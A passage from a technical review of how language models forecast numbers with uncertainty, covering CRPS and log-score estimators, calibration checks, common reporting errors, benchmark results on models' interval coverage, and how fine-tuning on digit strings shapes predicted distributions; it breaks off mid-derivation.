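Park and colleagues give an example with three samples, 3, 4 and 8, and a true value of 5. The distances to the truth are 2, 1 and 3, which average 2. The distances between samples are 1, 5 and 4, and the formula counts each pair in both orders, so they total 20. The usual estimator divides this total by 2K², where K is the number of samples, and subtracts the result from the average distance to the truth, which gives 2 − 20/18 = 0.889. The "fair" estimator divides by 2K(K − 1) instead, which gives 2 − 20/12 = 0.333.

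The value 0.889 is the exact CRPS of a forecast that gives a probability of one third to each of 3, 4 and 8. If the three numbers are instead a sample from an underlying distribution, the usual estimator understates that distribution's spread, because K of the K² pairs it averages over compare a sample with itself. This makes the score too high by E|X − X′|/(2K) on average. The fair estimator leaves out those pairs, so on average it equals the underlying distribution's CRPS.

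The fair estimator is very noisy for a single case. With only two samples, one on each side of the truth, it is zero whether they are 49 and 51 or 0 and 100. It is useful only as an average over many cases.

The bias of the usual estimator can reverse a comparison between models with different numbers of samples. Suppose the true values have an SD of 1 around a mean that both forecasters know. A perfect forecaster who provides 8 samples per case gets an average score of 0.635. An overconfident forecaster who provides 64 samples with half the true SD gets a lower score, 0.614, and so appears better. For this reason, *Stress-Testing Dynamical and Generative Downscaling Using Subseasonal Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2026) uses the fair estimator to compare rainfall forecasts with different numbers of samples.

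The same bias favours overconfidence when the number of samples is equal. With three samples per case, the usual estimator is lowest on average for a forecast with about 53% of the true SD, and with 32 samples for one with 94%. (The effect is more serious in training, where an optimiser can exploit it.)

The fair estimator requires independent samples. Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods*, studied corrections to weather forecasts that adjust each sample using the mean of all of them. This makes the samples depend on one another, and the forecasts with the best fair score were then too wide. Separate calls to a language model with the same prompt give independent samples, but guesses listed in one response are not independent, because the earlier guesses are part of the model's input when it generates the later ones.

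The usual estimator can be a reasonable choice. *WeatherNext 3* (2026), a paper on a machine-learning weather model, keeps it because the samples come from several training runs and are not independent. The paper adds that users receive a finite set of forecasts, whose quality the usual estimator measures directly, and that the difference between the estimators is small at around 50 samples. For a perfect Gaussian forecast, the difference is about 2%.

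### What CRPS can hide, and the log score

CRPS is best on average for the true distribution, but it may be only slightly worse for a badly calibrated one. Take outcomes from a normal distribution with an SD of 1 and a Gaussian forecast with the right mean and an SD of s. The difference between a draw and the outcome has a variance of 1 + s², and the difference between two draws has a variance of 2s². Since the average size of a normal variable with mean zero and SD σ is σ√(2/π), the expected CRPS is

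(√(2(1 + s²)) − s)/√π.

At s = 1 this is 0.564, and at s = 0.5 it is 0.610, only 8% worse. Halving the SD reduces the credit for spread from 0.564 to 0.282, but this is nearly offset by a drop in the average distance between draws and outcomes from 1.128 to 0.892. Coverage of the 90% interval, however, falls to 59%, because the interval extends only 0.82 true SDs on either side of the mean.

| Forecast SD (true SD = 1) | Coverage of 90% interval | Expected CRPS | Expected 90% interval score | Expected log score |
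|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 0.610 | 6.27 | 2.23 |
| 1 | 90% | 0.564 | 4.13 | 1.42 |
| 2 | 99.9% | 0.656 | 6.58 | 1.74 |

CRPS is even less sensitive to spread when the predicted means are poor. On the memory task, Park and colleagues reported CRPS values, normalised within the dataset, for models trained in three ways. Supervised fine-tuning gave 0.071 with an average predicted SD of 2,070 bytes, and a reward based on the whole set of samples gave 0.070 with an SD of 303 bytes. Training on squared error gave 0.072, although the model's spread had collapsed to 0.002 bytes. A million-fold difference in spread barely affected the score because the mean absolute errors were around 29,000 bytes, so a credit for spread of one or two thousand bytes could make little difference.

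The log score is much more sensitive to overconfidence. It is −log f(y), where f(y) is the probability density that the forecast gives to the true value. The table uses natural logarithms. When the forecast SD is half the true SD, an outcome two true SDs from the mean is four forecast SDs away, where the density is tiny, so the score is large.

*Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani, 2025) proves that this difference in sensitivity is general. If one forecast's scale is too small by some factor and another's is too large by the same factor, the expected CRPS is always lower for the one that is too small. The log score does the opposite for normal distributions and many others, but not for all. When the leading teams in a collection of US Covid-19 forecasts were ranked, one team placed sixth under the log score and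 second under CRPS.

The log score also has weaknesses. Like cross-entropy, it gives no credit for probability placed near the outcome. A single outcome with a density near zero can dominate the average over a test set. The log score also requires a density. Token probabilities can supply one, but samples need smoothing first. For example, a histogram of 64 samples with narrow bars gives most values a probability of zero, so the score is infinite if one of those values is the outcome.

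*Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (Landsgesell and Knoll, 2026) recommends adding the continuous ranked logarithmic score (CRLS), which replaces the squared difference in CRPS with a logarithm. Like CRPS, CRLS depends on the distance between the forecast and the outcome, but it gives a heavier penalty when the forecast treated the outcome as nearly impossible. If the forecast consists of raw samples, CRLS is infinite whenever the outcome lies outside their range. Weighted versions of CRPS emphasise one tail or the other. A score that checks the forecast at only a few thresholds can miss errors in the tails altogether.

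### Comparing the predicted SD with the actual error

If predicted SDs are informative, errors should be larger where the SDs are larger. Park and colleagues plotted the two against each other on logarithmic scales, using the mean of the samples as the point estimate, and found the strongest correlation for the model trained on whole sets of samples. A correlation shows whether the model can tell easy inputs from hard ones, but multiplying every SD by 100 leaves it unchanged, so it is not evidence of calibration.

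Individual cases are a poor guide to calibration, because even a perfect Gaussian forecast with an SD of σ has an error below 0.1σ about 8% of the time. A better check is to sort the cases by predicted SD, divide them into groups of equal size, and compare each group's root mean square predicted SD with its root mean square error. The two should be equal in every group.

Having few samples distorts this comparison. With K samples, the variance calculated with a divisor of K is on average (K − 1)/K of the true variance. The sample mean also has random error, which raises the expected squared error by a factor of (K + 1)/K. Roberts therefore multiplies the ratio of spread to error by √((K + 1)/(K − 1)), which is 1.41 for three samples and 1.03 for 32.

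A corrected ratio of 1 over the whole test set is necessary for calibration but not sufficient. In the example with easy and hard programs, a model that predicts an SD of 2.24 kilobytes for every program has a ratio of 1, because 2.24² is about the average of 1² and 3². Landsgesell and colleagues also report the mean of the predicted SDs, which measures sharpness, and the SD of the predicted SDs across cases, which they call dispersion. This model's dispersion is zero, which shows that it does not distinguish easy programs from hard ones. High dispersion is desirable only if the difficulty of the inputs varies.

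Qin and Andriushchenko made a similar comparison with interval widths. All the models gave wider intervals when the midpoint was further from the truth. However, they divided both the width and the error by the true value. An unexpectedly small true value makes both ratios large, which can produce a positive trend on its own.

### Common errors in reporting

Many papers on numerical prediction report only the root mean square error (RMSE), R² (the share of the variance in the true values that the predictions explain) or rank correlation. These metrics assess only the point estimate. Landsgesell and Knoll criticise the same practice in research on tabular foundation models, which are neural networks that predict a missing column from the labelled rows of a table. Two leading models produce full distributions, TabPFN as a histogram and TabICLv2 as 999 quantiles. But the main benchmarks rank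 them by RMSE or R², so developers have no incentive to improve anything except the point estimate.

To test whether this matters, they compared TabICLv2 with a version of TabPFN on 20 public datasets. In the median comparison, TabICLv2's mean absolute error was only 0.16% lower, while its interval score at the 95% level was 2.15% better. On some individual datasets, one measure improved while another worsened. On house prices in Ames, Iowa, TabICLv2's R² was 32 percentage points higher, but its interval score was 13.5% worse. On Brazilian house prices, its absolute error was 13.8% higher, but its interval score was 31.9% better.

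Landsgesell and Knoll interpret the Ames result as overconfidence, with intervals that narrowed too much as the point estimates improved. That is plausible, but the interval score alone is not enough to show it, and their six metrics did not include coverage.

Their later benchmark with Wenzel supports the general argument, since the ranking of models across its 101 datasets again depended on which score was used. However, the differences in CRPS between the leading models were mostly negligible, so distributional scores may matter less for choosing among good models than for detecting a bad one. There are clearer examples of bad models among language models, such as Park and colleagues' collapsed model, which still ranked programs well.

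Some papers look at the samples but measure only their distance to the truth. *Beyond Token-level Supervision* (2025), which trains language-model-style decoders to predict numbers, reports RMSE, R² and rank correlation in its main results. It also tracks what it calls the Wasserstein-1 distance between the output distribution and the target. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. When the target is a single true value, all of the probability has to move to that value, so the distance equals the mean absolute error of the samples, E|X − y|.

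This is the first term of CRPS without the term that rewards spread, and it is not a proper scoring rule. In the Gaussian example, it is 1.128 for the true distribution, 0.892 for a forecast with half the true SD, and 0.798 for one that puts all its probability on the mean. Lower scores are better, so the score improves as the forecast becomes more overconfident. Comparing distributions requires many outcomes for the same input, or a synthetic task in which the true distribution is known. With only one outcome per input, one can instead average a proper scoring rule over many inputs.

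Another error is to report coverage only after recalibration, which adjusts the intervals using held-out cases with known answers. If a model's SDs are all half as large as they should be, doubling them raises coverage of the 90% intervals from 59% to 90%. The adjusted figure fairly describes the combined system, but it does not show how wrong the model's own samples were. Even a model that gives every input the same tiny SD can reach 90% overall with a large enough multiplier, although its intervals will all have the same width. Park and colleagues give the error in 90% coverage only after recalibration, so a reader cannot tell from that figure what the raw samples would have covered. Reporting coverage both before and after recalibration would avoid the problem.

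Averaging scores over quantities of different sizes is also misleading, because CRPS, pinball loss and the interval score are all in the same units as the quantity being predicted. Suppose nine of ten quantities are around 10 and the last is around 10 million. Widening the last interval by 1% of the quantity adds 100,000 to its score and 10,000 to the average, far more than any plausible error in the other nine would add.

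Qin and Andriushchenko deal with this by computing the interval score on the logarithms of the outcome and the interval's endpoints. For an outcome of 23, the interval [10, 20] scores ln 2 + 20 × ln(23/20) = 3.49, and [5, 30] scores ln 6 = 1.79. The scores would be the same if every number were a million times larger. The logarithm preserves the order of values, so percentiles remain percentiles and the score remains proper. But this method works only for positive quantities, so it cannot be used for a temperature in Celsius or a company's profit.

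Landsgesell and colleagues instead compare models within each dataset before averaging. They either rank the models or standardize each model's score by subtracting the mean across models and dividing by the SD. The two methods gave nearly the same rankings, with a mean correlation of 0.97. Both give only relative results, so a model's standing can change when other models are added, and the best of several badly calibrated models will still rank first.

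A few extreme cases can dominate a dataset's average score. On the GPU latency task, Park and colleagues' distribution-based training had a worse mean CRPS than supervised fine-tuning, 0.339 against 0.307. When they left out the worst 2% of cases, about 20 programs, their method scored slightly better. They attribute the original result to a small number of difficult cases and to the model's narrower distributions, which had an average SD of 0.005 milliseconds compared with 0.014. But a test of calibration should detect large errors made with narrow distributions, so the full average is more relevant to anyone who plans to rely on the intervals.

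## How well calibrated the stated intervals of general-purpose models are

When general-purpose language models state 90% intervals for future quantities, the intervals contain the true value about 60 to 80% of the time. These figures come from QuantSightBench (Qin and Andriushchenko, April 2026), which tested models released between mid-2025 and early 2026. Later tests on newer models also found that intervals contained the true value less often than stated, but their results conflict with earlier work on whether more capable models forecast better.

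### Forecasting questions from the news

Qin and Andriushchenko used an automated pipeline to write 1,000 numerical questions from news articles. About a quarter concern business, finance and technology, and the rest cover topics that include politics, transport, sport and education. The answers became available between September 2025 and January 2026, after the training data of all 11 models tested had ended. Each model gave a lower bound, a median and an upper bound in three settings: with the question alone, with a short background text, and with a tool for searching about 320,000 older news articles.

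With the search tool, coverage was 79.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 76.4% for Grok 4, 75.3% for GPT-5.4, 62.7% for GLM-4.7 and 61.5% for DeepSeek v3.2. The standard error is at most 1.6 percentage points, so the shortfalls from 90% are too large to be due to chance, although the order of the top few models is uncertain. If the prediction errors were normally distributed and the intervals well centred, Gemini's intervals would need to be 31% wider to reach 90% coverage, and DeepSeek's 89% wider.

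The actual misses were probably larger than a normal distribution would produce. GPT-5.4 had a mean interval score of 7.32 on the logarithmic scale. Each miss adds 20 times the natural logarithm of the factor by which the interval missed. If the model's upper bounds were typically twice its lower bounds, the intervals that missed did so by a factor of 3.8 on average. A few huge errors could also explain the score. An error by a factor of 1,000, such as confusing millions with billions, adds 138, so errors of this size on one question in 20 would account for nearly all of the mean score.

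Some questions test search more than forecasting. Two of the paper's three examples had answers that were public before September 2025. One asks for the death toll of an Air India crash in June 2025, and the other asks for a climate finance target that governments set in November 2024. A model that finds a published answer can safely give a narrow interval, so coverage on questions about future events may be lower than overall coverage.

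Coverage was lower for larger true answers, although grouping the questions by outcome exaggerates the decline. Several models' intervals contained fewer than half of the answers above 100,000. Interval scores were also much worse for the largest answers, reaching 23.7 for Gemini 3 Pro, and several models scored poorly on answers between 0 and 1. Mistakes about units could explain the poor scores at both extremes, since a model can confuse 0.05 with 5% or millions with billions.

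The number of searches is a better indicator of difficulty because it is known before the outcome. Across all models, coverage fell from about 86% on questions with one search to 65% on those with five. Models probably search more when they have not found a clear answer. A calibrated model would widen its intervals enough on such questions to keep coverage at 90%. The models widened their intervals on harder questions, but evidently not enough. Weaker models searching more often could also explain part of the decline.

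### Reasoning effort, search and the wording of the prompt

More reasoning had a mixed effect. Qin and Andriushchenko varied it for four models in the setting with background text and no search:

| Model | Coverage, low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4% | 69.7% | 72.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9% | 71.4% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1% | not available | 65.0% |
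| GPT-5.1 | 77.1% | 78.4% | 76.0% |

Only the improvement for Opus 4.5 is large compared with the sampling error. The model's interval score also improved, from 7.45 to 6.74, so the improvement did not come only from wider intervals.

Access to search helped open-weight models such as GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek v3.2 the most. With search, coverage was 74.6% for GPT-5.1 and 68.0% for Sonnet 4.5, lower than at any effort level in the table. This may be because relevant articles led these models to narrow their intervals by more than their errors shrank.

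Coverage also depends on whether the prompt names a confidence level. GPT-5.4's coverage was 75.3% when the prompt mentioned 90% and 68.2% when it named no level. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 73.6% and 67.0%. The models therefore widen their intervals when the prompt mentions 90%, but the lower figures are not calibration errors in themselves, because an interval with no stated level has no correct coverage. Three models also received targets of 80% and 95%. They widened their intervals for higher targets, but their coverage fell further short as the target rose.

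### Series that grow fast and may break

In QuantSightBench, newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally had better coverage than their predecessors. But Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) reported in *Is Capability a Liability?* that more capable models had worse CRPS on quantities that grow faster than linearly and may then stop growing or collapse, such as cases in an epidemic or house prices in a bubble.

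Merrill and colleagues tested 29 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, all from the same generation as those in QuantSightBench or earlier. Each model gave five percentiles, from the 10th to the 90th. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks, and computed its rank correlation with forecast accuracy across models. A positive correlation means that more capable models tend to forecast better.

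*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) includes questions about Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which civilisations build cities and fight wars. The game's built-in AI plays all the civilisations. At turn 60, the software pauses the game and writes a report on each civilisation's history and current state. The model uses this report to predict quantities such as the number of cities or the size of the treasury 30 to 210 turns later. The games are newly generated, so the answers cannot be in any training data. Nine models answered questions about the report with almost no errors, so misreading it is unlikely to explain bad forecasts.

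Merrill and colleagues found a correlation of +0.67 at 30 turns and −0.42 at 210 turns (95% confidence interval −0.72 to −0.02). At the longest horizon, the correlation was negative for all four quantities that often decline (treasury, territory, population and number of cities) and positive for the two that rarely or never do (number of technologies and overall score).

Much of this result depends on the treasury, which fell by more than 40% from its peak in 91% of games. The correlation was −0.46 for the treasury, compared with −0.12 for population and −0.10 for number of cities. The combined correlation for the other three declining quantities was −0.26, which could be chance. Treasury forecasts were also badly calibrated at the lower end. Lee and colleagues report that about half of the outcomes at the longest horizons fell below the stated 10th percentile.

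To find out which feature of the series mattered, Merrill and colleagues simulated 50 epidemics with a standard model that divides a population into susceptible, infected and recovered people (SIR). They gave the language models 60 days of case counts as plain numbers, without saying what they represented. At some point between day 70 and day 149, an intervention cut transmission by 30 to 70%, and cases peaked and fell. The correlation between the language models' capability and accuracy was −0.62, meaning that more capable models tended to be less accurate. The correlation was +0.61 in a control with linear growth and a similar drop, and +0.70 when the drop was permanent.

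A crash alone therefore does not produce the reversal. But fast growth did not continue in any of the experiment's series, so extrapolating it was always a mistake. A model given only 60 unlabelled numbers could not have inferred this, and a sensible forecaster might have given continued growth some probability.

The reversal also appeared in real data on Covid-19, US house prices and hyperinflation, with correlations between −0.54 and −0.67. Merrill and colleagues chose those episodes because they knew the trend had broken. Their measles data are less selective, covering 1,339 seasons in individual US states from 1928 to 1962, with forecasts starting while cases were rising. The correlation was +0.64 two weeks ahead and −0.41 twenty weeks ahead. Modern influenza data, where growth is less explosive, showed no reversal.

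These forecasts also used unlabelled numbers, which few real users would provide. When the prompt included one sentence explaining that the measles series tracked a communicable disease, the correlation at 20 weeks went from −0.50 to −0.08 for the 23 models in that comparison. Naming the country and start date changed the Covid-19 correlation from −0.49 to +0.39.

Naming the country and period made no difference to the hyperinflation forecasts, although four models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 direct questions about these episodes. One Claude Opus 4.6 forecast for Brazil mentioned that a currency reform might stabilise prices but still followed the trend, and its median was about seven million times too high.

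### Errors in the upper quantile

CRPS has the same units as the quantity, so one extreme percentile can outweigh many good forecasts. If there turn out to be 500 measles cases in a week, a 90th percentile of 1,000 has a pinball loss of 0.1 × 500 = 50, while one of 100,000 has a loss of 9,950. For the four quantities in the game that often decline, the correlation between capability and accuracy for the 90th percentile fell from +0.78 at the shortest horizon to −0.57 at the longest. The correlation for the 10th percentile changed little.

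A score based on a single threshold may not show this at all. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. Two forecasts that differ only in their 90th percentile assign the same probability to exceeding any value below their 75th, so they get the same Brier score on a question about such a value. When Merrill and colleagues turned the game forecasts for the declining quantities into probabilities of exceeding the median outcome, the correlation with capability was +0.50, compared with −0.51 for CRPS on the same forecasts.

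In the measles data, the Brier correlation was positive at every threshold tested, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of actual outcomes. CRPS is the sum of Brier scores over all possible thresholds, so the reversal must come mainly from thresholds higher than nearly all real outcomes. More capable models were better at judging whether cases would exceed an ordinary level, but some also put probability on implausibly high values.

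Despite those extreme values, the 90th percentiles were usually too low. At the longest horizon in the game, only 61% of outcomes for the declining quantities fell below the stated 90th percentile, and for measles at 16 weeks only 21% did. More capable models came closer to 90% in both cases (correlations of +0.53 and +0.54) and gave wider distributions.

Merrill and colleagues argue that raising the upper quantile improved calibration in the rare cases with high outcomes but made forecasts worse in the more common cases where outcomes stayed near the median. The measles figures don't fit this argument, because 79% of outcomes exceeded the 90th percentile. A few enormous overshoots are a better explanation. At 16 weeks, the best models had a mean CRPS of about 400 cases, while at least three models were above 100,000.

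The disagreement with QuantSightBench is therefore smaller than it appears. More capable models generally had better coverage in QuantSightBench, and their upper percentiles also had better coverage in the game and for measles. Their average CRPS in original units was worse for one class of series. QuantSightBench could not easily have shown this because its questions cover ordinary news and its interval score uses logarithms. A hospital that planned its capacity around the more capable models' 90th percentiles would run out of beds less often, but might occasionally plan for an impossibly large number of patients.

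### Scale and post-training in Llama 3.1

Models from different companies differ in many ways at once, so Merrill and colleagues also compared four versions of Llama 3.1: the 70-billion-parameter and 405-billion-parameter models, each in a base version, which had only been pretrained, and an instruct version, which had also been post-trained. Base models do not reliably follow instructions, so all four models continued a list of numbers, and ten sampled continuations formed the predictive distribution. The experiment therefore tests sampled distributions rather than stated percentiles.

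The table gives the CRPS of forecasts 210 days ahead for 100 simulated epidemics and 100 linear series. The trimmed mean leaves out the series with the highest and lowest scores.

| Llama 3.1 version | Epidemics, median | Epidemics, trimmed mean | Linear series, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B base | 190 | 3,100 | 5.3 |
| 70B instruct | 230 | 1.1 million | 6.4 |
| 405B base | 680 | 67,000 | 5.4 |
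| 405B instruct | 23,000 | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ | 5.4 |

Both scale and post-training made the epidemic forecasts worse, and the larger, post-trained model did worst. At 70 billion parameters, post-training barely changed the score on the typical series, but it made the score at least ten times worse in 41% of cases. At 405 billion parameters, it did so in 63% of cases. The simulated populations had at most a million people, so the largest errors come from forecasts that continued exponential growth far beyond what was possible. The four versions had similar scores when forecasting sixteen days ahead.

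The larger base model did worse than the smaller one, so at least some of the effect can arise without post-training. The effect of post-training is harder to interpret because Meta combines instruction tuning, human feedback and safety training, and has not released the intermediate versions. The instruct models also received bare numbers without the chat format used in their training, which may have contributed to their errors.

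### Results for newer models

The newest results are in *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026), a November follow-up with the same short title as the June paper. Most of its forecasts date from September 2026, and its 24 models include Claude Fable, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and older ones such as Llama 4 Scout. The researchers replayed each of eight Freeciv games 1,000 times from turn 60 so they could compare a forecast with a distribution of outcomes rather than a single outcome.

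This time, more capable models gave better distributions. The correlation for numerical questions was +0.59 overall and positive at every horizon up to 150 turns. In the May paper, the correlation at 150 turns was −0.36. The newer models may be part of the reason, but the questions also no longer included the treasury, which had shown the strongest reversal, and the researchers scaled the scores differently. Because these changes coincided, we can't tell from these results whether newer models still have the problem.

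The intervals were still much too narrow or badly placed. Depending on the model, the stated 90% intervals contained between 22% and 77% of the replayed outcomes. At 150 turns, 56% of outcomes exceeded the stated 75th percentile, when at most 25% should have. The models had only a written report, while the replays started from the full state of the game. However, a calibrated forecaster would have widened its intervals to allow for the missing information. The exact coverage figures are uncertain because there were only eight games.

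Every model also did worse than a simple rule that took the current value and added the changes seen in other games. The rule's excess score, which is how far its CRPS was above the best achievable, scaled for each type of question, was 0.070. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.402. Claude Fable, which ranked highest on the capability index, scored 0.641, close to the average of 0.65. The comparison with the rule is somewhat unfair because the rule used results from other games, which the models did not see.

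Lee and colleagues also ran simulated epidemics with a prompt that described the disease, the population of 5,000 and the transmission rate. The correlation between capability and accuracy was +0.75, compared with −0.62 for the unlabelled epidemics in the May paper. The description gives the model an upper limit on the number of cases, which rules out endless growth. But only 7 of the 24 models did better than the standard SIR equations applied to the same information.

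The November paper includes measles forecasts from 28 models for the same 1,339 seasons. These are probably the older models, since the number of models and the seasons match the May study. Twenty weeks ahead, 82% of outcomes exceeded the stated 75th percentile. In a smaller matched set, labelling the data as measles raised this share from 85.5% to 91.8%, although in the May paper a hint about the type of data had weakened the reversal in CRPS. Both results make sense if labels lead models to lower their upper percentiles, which prevents extreme overshoots but leaves more outcomes above the interval. Lee and colleagues caution that they used the complete season to select forecasts made before the peak, so a real forecaster would face a different mix of cases.

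### What the comparisons can show about cause

QuantSightBench compares models that differ in size, training data and post-training, so it cannot show why newer ones have better coverage. The correlations with ECI have the same limitation. Merrill and colleagues partly addressed it by analysing ten OpenAI models separately, which gave a correlation of −0.80 in the game, but these models also differ in more than capability. The linear control isolates the effect of the series' shape, and the Llama comparison separates the effect of size from that of post-training as a whole.

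None of these designs isolates the effect of a pointwise objective. The companies do not disclose how much of their training involves rewards for numerical predictions, or whether those rewards depend on distance from the target. Even if they did, the width of a stated interval may depend more on how people write about uncertainty than on any numerical loss. To isolate the objective's effect, researchers would have to train copies of one model on the same data with different losses or rewards and compare the resulting spreads, as Park and colleagues did for program memory.

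## What supervised fine-tuning on number strings teaches about uncertainty

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on number strings does not by itself push a model towards overconfidence, because its expected loss is lowest when the model outputs the true distribution. Suppose the label is 5464 and the model gives the four digits probabilities of 0.8, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3, each conditional on the digits before it. The cross-entropy losses are 0.22, 0.69, 0.51 and 1.20, which add up to 2.63. The probability of the whole number is the product of the four probabilities, 0.072, and −ln 0.072 is also 2.63. The summed cross-entropy over digits is therefore the log score of the model's distribution over whole numbers, and the log score is a proper scoring rule.

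Let q(y) be the true probability of the value y for a given input, and p(y) the model's probability. The expected loss is

−Σ q(y) ln p(y) = −Σ q(y) ln q(y) + Σ q(y) ln(q(y)/p(y)).

The first term on the right does not depend on the model. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if p equals q and positive otherwise. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the optimum is the true distribution, including its spread. This also holds for continuous quantities, because the digits divide them into narrow ranges of fixed width.

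*Beyond Token-level Supervision* repeats the common and correct criticism that cross-entropy treats digits as unrelated categories and ignores the size of the number. This criticism concerns how much data a model needs to learn the distribution, and does not show that the loss has the wrong optimum.

### Digits as a tree of ranges

Song and Bahri analyse two ways of writing the target. The normalised format rescales all targets to between 0 and 1 and writes each with a fixed number of digits. In binary, each digit halves the range, so 011 stands for the range from 3/8 to 1/2. The normalised format needs known limits on the targets, and one extreme target can squeeze all the others into a few ranges.

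The exponent–mantissa format, which Akhauri and colleagues also used, does not require limits on the values, but the gaps between the numbers it can represent grow with their size. With a three-digit mantissa, neighbouring values are 0.001 apart near 0.546 and 10 apart near 5,460.

Models need less training data when they write the mantissa as separate digits. *OmniPred* (2024) compared this format with one that gave each possible mantissa its own token, which required about 18,000 tokens. On one group of tasks, models trained on a single task had an error of 0.21 with separate digits and 0.73 with single tokens. When one model trained on many tasks together, the error was 0.15 with either format.

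For the normalised binary format, Song and Bahri derive how far the learned density is from the true density f. Their measure, the risk, is the expected squared difference between the two densities, integrated over the range. With N independent draws from f and k binary digits, it is approximately

2^(−2k)/12 · ∫f′(y)² dy + 2^k/N.

The derivation assumes that the model can represent any distribution over k digits and that training finds the best fit to the data, which is the share of draws in each range. The result is a histogram with bars of width 2^(−k). The first term is the bias from using flat bars for a sloping density. Within a bar, the error is the slope times the distance from the middle, and the average square of that distance is the squared width divided by 12. The second term is the variance from the random number of draws in each range.

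Take a normal density with a mean of 0.5 and an SD of 0.25, cut off at 0 and 1. The integral is about 9.45, and with N = 16,384 the formula gives:

| Binary digits (k) | Ranges | Bias term | Variance term | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 0.0031 | 0.0010 | 0.0041 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.0008 | 0.0020 | 0.0027 |
| 6 | 64 | 0.0002 | 0.0039 | 0.0041 |
| 10 | 1,024 | below 0.0001 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |

Five digits are best, which agrees with Song and Bahri's experiment on the same density. Each further digit divides the bias term by four and doubles the variance term, so the best number of ranges grows only as the cube root of N. Adding one decimal digit therefore requires about 1,000 times as much data.

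A rough density can still produce good intervals. With ten digits, each range gets about 16 of the 16,384 draws on average, so the bars are uneven. But the 5th and 95th percentiles of those draws are accurate however finely the digits divide the range.

With only 1,024 draws and more than nine digits, the digit-by-digit model had a much lower risk than the formula predicts. A histogram head still followed the formula closely. Song and Bahri suggest that the digit-by-digit model and its training favour smooth distributions, so the model does not reproduce the gaps between the draws.

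### Density estimation in practice

Song and Bahri also tested whether such models learn distributions that change with the input. They attached a small digit-by-digit decoder to a network that reads tables of numbers, and trained both from scratch. With unlimited training data, the decoder reproduced distributions of various shapes, apart from a few outliers. Samples at a temperature of about 1 matched the true distribution best. Lower temperatures removed the outliers but also lost some of the distribution's shape.

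A mixture of Gaussians had a lower (better) negative log-likelihood than both decoder formats on 13 of 25 public datasets, but it sometimes failed badly. On one dataset it scored 7.49, compared with 0.12 and 0.19 for the decoders. The histogram head scored worse than the decoders on all 25.

The scores are probably not on a common scale, though. On the TamiElectric dataset, the mixture scored 0.01, the normalised decoder 0.69 and the histogram head 2.70. These are close to what a uniform guess would score on three different scales: 0 as a density on the unit interval, ln 2 = 0.69 as an average per binary digit, and ln 16 = 2.77 as a choice among 16 ranges. If the decoder's figures are averages over four binary digits, they must be multiplied by four to be comparable with those of a 16-range histogram. The decoder would then score 1.36 against the histogram's 1.33 on the Airfoil dataset and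 1.52 against 1.56 on Housing, so its advantage would largely disappear there. The mixture's score of 7.49 is far worse than a uniform guess on any of these scales.

### Why trained models fall short of the optimum

The experiments used small models with ideal number formats. Larger models fine-tuned on real data can produce distributions that are much too narrow. In Park and colleagues' memory experiment, the SFT model's average SD was about a fourteenth of its mean absolute error.

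One reason is that the formula counts N draws for the same input, while most regression datasets, including the memory data from Akhauri and colleagues, have one label per input. A model can learn a spread from such data only by treating similar programs alike. If it cannot distinguish ten programs, it has to give all ten the same probabilities for the first digit. When seven of the labels start with 5 and three with 6, the average loss on that digit is lowest, at 0.61, if the model gives 5 a probability of 0.7 and 6 a probability of 0.3.

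Repeated passes through the data can undo this. When each program has only one label, a model flexible enough to fit any distribution will learn to put nearly all its probability on that label. It may do this by recognising each program from incidental details such as variable names. If it then gives the correct first digit a probability of 0.99, the training loss for that digit falls to 0.01. But if the model is equally confident about new programs and picks the right digit only 70% of the time, its loss on them is 1.39, more than twice what it would be with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3.

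The usual protection against overfitting is to stop training when the loss on held-out data stops improving. Song and Bahri held out a tenth of the training set for this purpose but still found that decoders above a certain size began to overfit. Choosing when to stop by RMSE or rank correlation offers less protection, because the point estimates can keep improving while the predicted distributions become too narrow.

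Cross-entropy also doesn't account for how close digits are to each other. If the labels for a group of similar inputs are 52, 53, 55 and 56, the loss doesn't favour 54 over 59, since neither appears. Adjacent numbers can share no digits, as with 39 and 40. To give each a probability of one half, the model must put equal probability on 3 and 4 as the first digit, then follow 3 with 9 and 4 with 0. It can learn this from the frequencies in the data, but only with enough examples.

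Finally, users often change the temperature when they sample, and the effect on a numerical prediction depends on where the digits change within the range of likely values. Suppose a calibrated model gives equal probability to every whole number from 45 to 54. The first digit is equally likely to be 4 or 5, and the possible second digits after each are equally likely, so a temperature of 0.5 changes nothing. If the range is instead 42 to 51, the first digit is 4 with a probability of 0.8. At a temperature of 0.5 this rises to 0.94, and the chance of a value of 50 or more falls from 20% to 6%. The SD falls from 2.87 to 2.52, even though this distribution originally had the same shape as the first, which did not change.

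### Penalties for distance between digits

Several researchers have combined cross-entropy with a term that depends on the distance between digits. In *Regress, Don't Guess*, Zausinger, Pennig and colleagues (2024) add a number token loss (NTL) with a weight of 0.3. Their preferred version, NTL-WAS, is the average distance between the correct digit and each possible digit, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. If the correct digit is 4 and has a probability of 0.8, moving the remaining 0.2 from 9 to 5 reduces the penalty from 1.0 to 0.2.

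The combined loss is no longer a proper score. On its own, the penalty is lowest when all the probability is on the median digit. Cross-entropy prevents that collapse but does not remove the bias. Let qⱼ be the true probability of digit j and dⱼ its expected distance from the true digit. Setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero gives the optimum

pⱼ = qⱼ/(μ + 0.3dⱼ),

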